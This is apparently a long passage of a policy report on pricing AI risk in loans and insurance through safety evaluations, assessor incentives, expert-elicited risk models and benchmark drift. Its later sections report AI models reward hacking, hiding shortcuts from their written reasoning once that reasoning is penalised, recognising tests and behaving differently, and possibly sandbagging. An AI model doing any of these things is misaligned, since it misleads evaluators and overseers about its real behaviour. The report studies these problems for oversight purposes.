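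Ratings can also move quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so an investor could not tell from the ranking alone how much of the movement came from the companies' conduct. The framework ratings are already out of date because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The institute notes that SaferAI, which produces these ratings, updated them in July 2026.

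A bond should at least use the numerical score rather than the letter grade. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B−, and xAI is 0.05 short of a D−, so with letter grades, one reviewer changing a score could change the price for either company.

Neither rating estimates a probability, and no one has shown that companies with low scores go on to cause more harm. A surcharge based on either rating would reward what experts consider good practice. That may be worth doing, but investors could not treat the surcharge as a measure of their expected loss.

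### Who chooses and pays the assessor

AIUC writes its own standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. It earns more when more companies pass, so it has a commercial reason to be lenient. Outside auditors are only a partial check, because AIUC decides which firms may audit. In July 2026 the company disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create "correlated false confidence", and that a certificate should never replace an institution's own judgement.

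Combining inspection with insurance can also make an assessor stricter, because an insurer that passes a dangerous system has to pay for the damage. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the TÜV inspection system as a precedent. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The incentive works only if the inspector bears a real share of the losses. According to AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs, "leading insurers" offer the cover, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of the risk it keeps. The incentive is also weaker for AI catastrophes than for boilers, which exploded often enough to expose a careless inspector. A lenient assessor of AI catastrophe risk could collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

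An assessor that depends on the company it assesses, and has no share in the losses, is in a weak position to criticise it. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. AI assessors are often small, so losing one client could ruin them. Some may also hire people from AI companies, who may still own shares in their former employers. Non-profit organisations can have such ties too. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third in SaferAI's ratings.

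Koivula, who worked at the Future of Life Institute, and Tlaie, who worked at SaferAI, propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Companies would still provide most of the money, but none of them could dismiss an assessor for an unfavourable report. The AI risk bond proposal has similar safeguards. A neutral body would assign auditors from an approved list, and auditors could not accept success fees or sell advice to the companies they audit. An oversight board would recheck a random sample of reports and penalise auditors for biased or incompetent ones.

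Rotating assessors takes extra work, because each new one has to learn how the developer's systems work and needs secure access to them. Good assessment is also expensive compared with the first bonds. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to about $10 million to $50 million. AI Frontiers estimates that each developer would pay a premium of about $10 million, so the assessment could cost up to five times as much as the cover. The expense would be easier to justify if lenders, ordinary insurers and regulators used the same results.

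## Turning a benchmark score into a probability of harm

The expected loss of 2% a year in the catastrophe bond proposal is an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, an insurer would need a way to convert a developer's test scores into a probability of harm. SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework ratings, has been developing a method for cyberattacks. Because there are no past AI disasters to learn from, SaferAI asks experts to estimate the chance and cost of an attack from a test score.

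### A pilot with five hacking puzzles

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI, March 2025) describes an early attempt to turn benchmark scores into a probability of harm. In its scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. Experts estimated only one step, the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

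The experts based their estimates on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five puzzles, which had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve and that the criminals had full use of the model.

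Of the 20 experts the researchers invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour online workshop. They came from think tanks, universities, companies and government bodies, and worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers dropped two experts' answers because those experts had misunderstood the question, so the published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people.

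The table averages the revised estimates that the paper lists.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

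The groups drew different conclusions from the puzzles. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the best performance from a model.

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the two groups. One member of group B initially estimated 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered the estimate to 30% after hearing the others. On each of the last three puzzles, the two remaining members of that group gave identical final estimates. An insurer that consulted only group B would have seen complete agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

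A premium would have depended heavily on the choice of group. If nothing else in the chain changes, the expected loss rises in proportion to the chance of success with the malware. For the hardest puzzle, a premium of $2 million without AI would become $5.7 million using group A's figures and $3.0 million using group B's.

The researchers noted that they had few experts and gave them little time, and that some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had pushed their estimates up. Participants also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and some had made different assumptions about these points. Murray and colleagues argue that more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people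 do a task with and without a model's help.

### From one link to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a fuller method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack, then keep the combinations that are realistic and that AI is likely to affect. For cyberattacks they kept nine, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.
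2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.
3. Estimate each parameter without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. As a check on their reviewers, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three.
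4. Assign an indicator to each parameter. The researchers looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. The latter has 40 tasks based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
5. Ask experts to estimate each parameter at about five levels of AI capability. The hardest task a model can solve more than nine times out of ten defines the level. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.
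6. Combine the answers. The researchers fit a probability curve to each one. A computer draws a value from every curve, works out the resulting damage and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible values for the expected damage per year.

When an attack needs every step to succeed, the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. When any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, if an attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

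Because the model multiplies its parameters, modest changes in several of them can have a large combined effect, as in this invented example:

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $99 million | 2.5 |

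A calculation like this can also put a value on a safety measure. If a developer's measure brought the chance of success back to 10%, the expected damage would fall from $99 million to $66 million a year. A government could compare that $33 million reduction with the cost of a subsidy.

However, the cyber models leave out safeguards. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, reasoning that determined people could still get around most safeguards in 2025. They suggest that future versions multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets access. Without that factor, a developer would earn no discount for better safeguards.

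The models also estimate the damage that attackers could do with any AI of a given capability, not the share from one developer's AI. If attackers can easily get an equally capable AI elsewhere, one developer's safeguards may prevent little damage overall, even if they protect the developer from lawsuits.

### What the nine cyberattack models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. The nine experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, which alone required about 50 estimates from each of them. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, gives the cost as $10,000 and the duration as eight weeks. The cost is small next to a premium of $10 million, but eight weeks is slow for a developer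 that releases a new model every few months.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. It lowered the expected damage in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the extreme values that had raised the average. An insurer that relied on these two results would charge less to cover a more capable model, partly because of how the simulated experts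 expressed their uncertainty.

Humans and simulated experts both made estimates for the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied along the chain, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

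The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer at every capability level. Experts who were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges to reflect the disagreement, but some barely did. The simulation uses those ranges, so overconfident experts make its results look more certain than they are.

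*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and has several co-authors from SaferAI, warns that using AI to estimate AI risk is circular, and that more capable systems might give biased or even strategic answers. An insurer that used Claude to help price a policy for Anthropic would face the same problem, because the customer's own product would influence the premium.

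Extreme losses are a further difficulty for insurers, because the simulation covers the experts' uncertainty about the average year but not the chance of a very bad one. Murray and colleagues say the method therefore probably underestimates total risk where rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they consider the results useful for comparisons and for setting priorities.

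Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. An insurer would still have to work out whether a given model provides that capability.

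Even the amount of cyber harm that would occur without AI is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tests its estimate of the harm from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against existing cyber harm of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. If AI adds a fixed percentage to existing harm, the estimate for the model is ten times as high with the largest figure as with the smallest. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to measure, because attackers are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see.

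### How errors multiply

Suppose an insurer multiplies three numbers to estimate that the expected loss on a policy is 2% of the cover. Each number could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, and the combined error depends on whether the three errors are related.

It is easiest to work with logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

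√(1.10² + 1.10² + 1.10²) = 1.90, and e^1.90 ≈ 6.7

If all three numbers are wrong in the same direction for the same reason, nothing cancels and the factors multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

| Errors | Combined factor | Range around 2% | Expected yearly loss on $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.7 | 0.3% to 13% | $0.3 million to $13 million |
| Shared | 27 | 0.07% to 54% | $0.07 million to $54 million |

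Under the catastrophe bond proposal, the coupon is at least five times the expected loss, so with independent errors it could be anything from 1.5% to 67% of the collateral. No developer would pay 67%, and 1.5% would be too little for any sensible investor if the true expected loss might be 13%.

An insurer that charged for the middle estimate would lose money on average, because the expected loss can be at most 2 percentage points below that 2% estimate but far more than 2 points above it. If 2% is the median and each factor of 3 marks the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the average expected loss is 3.9% with independent errors. With shared errors it is about 9.7%, even if losses can't exceed the full cover. To break even, the insurer would have to charge about twice the middle estimate if the errors are independent and about five times if they are shared.

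As in the AI risk bond model, reducing the uncertainty would therefore lower the price. The uncertainty also affects the size of any discount. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth 1% of the cover if the expected loss is 2% of the cover, but only 0.15% if the expected loss is 0.3%, and more than 6% if it is 13%. The insurer and the developer could agree that the safeguard halves the risk and still disagree widely about how large the discount should be.

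Shared errors are more likely than independent ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that writes malware well is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Experts who underestimate the model on one step are likely to underestimate it on the next. Estimating the connection between each pair of parameters directly takes a lot of work, since five parameters have 10 pairs and ten parameters have 45.

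SaferAI's simulation partly allows for shared errors. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is optimistic about several steps, the run reflects this. But if every expert makes the same mistake, such as inferring too much from Cybench puzzles, the simulation can't reveal it.

### Asking for the total instead

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, one critic suggested asking experts directly how much damage a new model will do. The critic argued that if AI makes attacks more profitable, criminals will attack more often, and companies will improve their defences once losses mount. Experts can account for both effects when they estimate the total, but a chain of fixed steps misses them. SaferAI conceded that treating the parameters as independent is a limitation, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, if asked for one total, they might each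 imagine a different attack without realising it.

SaferAI also said that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic considered this a poor reason to prefer them, because if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organisers have decided that by themselves. This objection is serious when setting a premium, which depends on the total. The chain of steps is more useful for deciding which safeguards deserve a discount. SaferAI would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but so far it has lacked the time and money.

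Neither approach solves the problem of missing scenarios. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current models may be lower bounds on risk, because they add up only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. A lower bound can help a government choose between safety measures, but an insurer that based its premium on one would tend to charge too little.

### When tests and outcomes come apart

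The obvious way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with real incidents, which SaferAI has not yet done for its models. Jackson and colleagues note that, for catastrophes, this comparison would require the events that the models are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still test parts of the chain, and SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known.

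The largest gap between tests and real use may be in biology, because people who know what to do may still be unable to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The two groups started with similar experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. An insurer that raised its premium because those models did well on written biology questions would have charged for an effect the trial did not detect.

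The trial doesn't rule out that the models could help a beginner. If 10% of people could do the tasks alone and AI help doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. An insurer would care a lot about a doubled risk. The models are also well over a year old, and a new trial would take much longer than a new benchmark run.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report raises the opposite concern, that an assessment might miss a real danger. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, a problem that gets worse if models can recognise when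 they are being tested. If more capable models raised the risk, the next review might still find it low and leave a lender's rate unchanged.

### When a correct ranking is enough

Defenders of evaluation-linked finance could reply that a funder only needs to know which developers are safer than others. Jackson and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that two risk models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safety measure as best.

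The reply is correct for a fixed pot of money. Suppose three developers have true yearly risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a government has enough computing time for two of them. If its estimates are all ten times too high, it will still choose the two safest. An industry fund that needs to raise $7 million a year could also charge the three developers $1 million, $2 million and $4 million despite the same error, but it would have to know that each is twice as risky as the one before, which a ranking doesn't show.

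An insurer can't ignore that error. If it sells each developer $100 million of cover, its expected losses are $7 million a year. If its estimates are ten times too low, it will collect only $700,000 in premiums and lose $6.3 million in an average year, even though it ranked its customers perfectly by risk. If they are ten times too high, it will ask for $70 million in premiums and probably sell no policies.

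Even a ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar for every developer. Suppose one developer is twice as risky as another, and each estimate has an independent error with the 6.7-fold range from the earlier example. The funder will then rank them correctly only about 66% of the time. If one developer is ten times as risky, this rises to about 92%. Shared errors distort a price the most, but they don't affect the ranking because they change both estimates by the same proportion.

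A funder that only wants to rank developers may not need a risk model. If the estimated damage always rises with a single benchmark score, the risk model will rank developers in the same order as the benchmark, at much greater expense. A risk model becomes useful when two benchmarks disagree. For example, SaferAI's experts thought that damage depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, so a developer whose AI model did better on BountyBench could rank as riskier even if it did worse on Cybench.

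The FDIC can tolerate errors in its overall level of premiums because banks can't easily leave the system, and it can charge all of them more after a bad year. But if a private insurer with five AI developers as customers raised everyone's premium to recover a loss, the safest developers would have the most reason to leave, and the insurer would be left with the riskiest ones.

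## How AI test scores are gamed and how they lose meaning over time

Every estimate in a risk model starts from a test score, so anything that distorts the score also distorts the price of financing. Developers can raise a score without making a system safer, training can have the same effect by accident, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Even an accurate score becomes less informative as models and attackers change and test questions leak.

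### Picking the best of many results

The best-documented case of gaming involves a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, which involved 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

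"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the ranking site Chatbot Arena, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on the site's leaderboard for images. Google privately tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

Publishing only the best of several results inflates a score even if the versions are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model without telling the operators. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

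Arena, which runs the site, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle. It put the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It also rejected a simulation in which ten private versions gained about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how widely the scores varied. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the main problem, that companies can hide their worse scores.

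The two sides are partly measuring different things. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. The scores of identical copies vary much less than that, and Arena is right that new votes remove any gain from luck. If voters like some versions more than others, the gain lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

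But a model that pleases Arena's voters may not be better at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model, rather than people, judges that test. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

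A developer can pass a safety test by luck, and no new votes come in later to correct the result, as they would on a leaderboard based on user votes. Suppose a loan requires that a developer's safeguards fail against no more than 5% of 200 attacks, and the true failure rate is 8%. The developer would pass a single test about 7% of the time. If it could take ten tests in private and submit the best result, it would pass 51% of the time, and with 27 tests, 86%. Combining the results of all ten tests removes this advantage, because the failure rate across 2,000 attacks would almost always be close to 8%.

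Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena plans a milder change. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. A lender could likewise make a discount provisional until the released model has been tested again.

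### Training that hides the fault

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

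If a loan's interest rate depended on how many shortcuts appeared in a model's written reasoning, the developer could save money by penalising the model in training for reasoning that shows them. The lender therefore needs measures that the developer does not use in training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A lender could verify such a claim only with access to training records.

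Models also learn to exploit tests during ordinary training. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often this happens across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, and above 10% for models from several other companies.

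An agent that had 100 such opportunities a week would cheat about once at the lowest of these rates and four times at Anthropic's. If a model often passes checks without doing the work, a lender also has less reason to trust its results on any automatically marked test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but many models can now tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better when tested. These models were prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge them. Their beliefs about the purpose of the test helped to explain the gap.

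The study also found that models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use. Behaviour tests may therefore rank developers correctly even if they overstate or understate how often models behave badly.

Other companies have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than Google's earlier models did, and that the evidence on how this recognition matters is mixed. At Anthropic, automated scores for misaligned behaviour fall as models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warned that the models' growing awareness that they are being evaluated complicates this result, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A loan tied to that score would carry the best terms for Fable, though part of its advantage might exist only in tests.

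More realistic tests help for a while, but as OpenAI points out, a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company therefore also monitors its models during training and after release. A lender could ask for the same monitoring, but the evaluator would then need access to records of real use, which contain customers' private information.

### What a discount rewards

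Evaluators can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something dangerous. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who tries once has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. The score therefore depends on the evaluator's effort as well as on the model.

A discount for low dangerous-capability scores would reward the developer for short tests, poor tools and testers who give up early. It would also reward the developer if the model deliberately underperformed, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The lender would do better to reward evaluators for finding capabilities and give the developer nothing for a low score alone.

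Paying for strong safeguards is safer, but it encourages developers to prepare for the attacks already in the test. Suppose known attacks succeed 10% of the time and new ones 20%, and that 30% of real attacks are new, so 13% of real attacks succeed overall. The developer then trains its safeguards on the known attacks and cuts their success rate to 1%. The test shows a 90% improvement, but real attacks still succeed 6.7% of the time, a fall of about half. If attackers respond by using only new methods, they succeed 20% of the time, compared with 13% before the training.

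Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to find other methods. But the discount should reflect how well the safeguards resist attacks the developer has not seen, so evaluators have to keep inventing new ones. Unlike the soft targets in some sustainability-linked loans, such a test can start out hard and become easy within months.

### An 18-month test and a five-year loan

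SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a respected test can lose its value. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024. Each came from a real bug in open-source software, and the model had to write a fix that passed hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

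One reason was that models had been exposed to the test material. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the checks required a feature that the task never mentioned, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes.

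The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the checks rejected correct repairs. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest honest score on the full set would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Three experts had reviewed each problem before publication and missed these faults.

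OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks.

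A five-year loan tied to SWE-bench Verified scores and signed when the test came out would run until August 2029. The test would have failed as an indicator after 18 months, with three and a half years left on the loan. The loan would need four tests in all if each replacement also lasted 18 months, or seven if each replacement lasted eight months.

SWE-bench Verified measures coding ability, and safety tests may stay meaningful for longer or shorter periods. But the same faults could do more damage in a safety test. Checks that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, which on a test of dangerous capability would make it look safer and earn the developer a discount.

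### Four causes of drift

Exposure is one of four causes of drift, and each affects capability and safeguard scores differently:

| Cause | Dangerous-capability score | Safeguard score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the model has seen the test items | Too high, so the model looks more dangerous | Too high, so the safeguards look stronger |
| Saturation: most models score near the top | Stops separating models | Stops separating models |
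| Better use of an old model | Too low, because users can now do more with it | May be too high, if new tools get around the safeguards |
| New threats | Unchanged, even if the capability now matters more or less | Too high, because the test contains only old attacks |

A developer has a financial reason to keep the answers to capability tests from leaking, because leaked answers make its model look dangerous, but it has no such reason to prevent leaks of the attacks used in safeguard tests, because those leaks make its product look better.

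MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, is a clear case of saturation. The best score was 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is hard to score above 93% honestly, and companies have stopped reporting the score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

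Better use of an old model is harder to notice because the model does not change. GPT-4 was good at solving problems step by step when users prompted it to, and developers later built reasoning models on that ability. If a developer has released a model's weights, outsiders can keep finding new ways to use it after the loan begins. The lender's recorded score then understates what the model can help outsiders do.

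New threats can make a score obsolete without any change to the model or the test. If a model's safeguards fail against 2% of the attacks known when a loan begins, they may still fail against 2% of those attacks three years later, even if criminals have since found a method that works half the time.

### Secret questions and the Japanese project

Keeping test items secret guards against exposure but makes the test harder to check. Japan's JAI-Trust project, a volunteer effort to build safety benchmarks, has been trying to balance these two concerns. It began in autumn 2025 and has worked under the country's AI Safety Institute since 2026. Its leader, 関根 (2026), argues in *JAI-Trust* that standards set by a single organisation are not enough, because companies struggle to evaluate their own models or do so dishonestly.

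The project compared four ways to run a test, which AISI Japan's *評価プラットフォーム* (2026) sets out:

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the items and the software | Anyone can inspect the test | Items can enter training data, and nobody collects the results |
| Developers upload their models to a server | Easy to compare models | Heavy load on the server, and no way to test models available only online |
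| The server connects to a system that the developer runs | Evaluators manage the process | Extra work for the developer, which can still see the items |
| The developer's computer fetches each prompt from the server and returns the answer | Scored items stay hidden, and results collect in one place | Outsiders cannot easily check the method |

JAI-Trust uses the last design, and a prototype has been tested on two small models. The server mixes dummy prompts with the real ones, so the developer does not know which ones count. It returns only an overall result, since scores for individual answers would help a developer tune its model to the test.

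The project plans to show a model's results by category, without a total score, and to hide model names in comparisons because publishing them could help or harm a company's business. A lender would need to know which results belong to its borrower and write its own rule for combining them. It would also need assurance that the model tested on the developer's computer was the one customers use. The design suits voluntary checks better than a contract with money at stake, unless an evaluator controls the computer.

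JAI-Trust still lists whether to put transparency or secrecy first as an open question. SWE-bench Verified supports both sides. Its test problems were published, so models could be trained on them, but anyone can also look for faults in the marking. A lender that uses a secret test could pay a second evaluator to audit the items under a confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy does not stop developers from preparing for a familiar style of test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which studies evaluators that hide part of their process, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though users there keep writing new questions.

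### New questions on an old scale

Evaluators can also replace the test items before each round. This limits the items' exposure and adds new attacks, but a lower score may then reflect either weaker safeguards or a harder test. Repeating some old items, known as anchors, helps evaluators tell which.

The usual method is item response theory, which school examiners also use. In its simplest form, the chance that safeguards stop an attack is

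P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the strength of the safeguards and d is the difficulty of the attack. The logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), is then just a − d. If the same safeguards face two sets of attacks, a cancels out, and the difference between the two results gives the difference in difficulty.

For example, suppose a developer's safeguards stop 90% of attacks in the first year. In the second year they stop 88% of the repeated attacks and 80% of the new ones:

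ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.99 − 1.39 = 0.61

The new attacks are harder by 0.61 in log-odds. On the original scale, the safeguards have fallen from 90% to 88%, rather than to 80%. The second year's new attacks can then serve as anchors for the third year. If the safeguards stop 85% of them, that equals about 91% on the original scale, because ln(0.85 / 0.15) + 0.61 = 2.34.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the progress of AI models over several years with a capabilities index built in a similar way. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the method puts many benchmarks on one scale and does not need every model to take every test. A lender could therefore replace a test that is no longer informative without rewriting the loan. The method works less well if safety has several dimensions, since safeguards against hacking may improve while those against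 biological misuse get worse.

Anchors also bring back the problem of exposure, because evaluators reuse them. Suppose the developer in the example has trained on the old attacks and now stops 96% of them. Evaluators using this method would greatly overestimate how hard the new attacks are and give the developer a score of 96% instead of 88%. Comparing several developers can reveal this, since the gap between scores on old and new items would be unusually large for the one that had trained on the anchors.

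A good link also needs many anchor items. With 50 anchors, a result of 88% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the change the lender wants to detect. With 400 anchors, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, but the evaluator must then keep all 400 secret.

### Surprise audits and retests

A scheduled test gives a developer time to prepare. If a company ran weaker safeguards on 10% of days, one audit on a random day would have a 10% chance of detecting this, and twelve would have a 72% chance. No AI company appears to accept unannounced audits by a lender. The closest arrangement is a plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety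 practices and report incidents.

Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems that a yearly visit would miss. But they can also grow close to the people they check, and they must protect everything they learn. Using several organisations, as Anthropic plans to, should make it harder for one sympathetic evaluator to hide a problem. The lender would still need a contractual right to see the findings.

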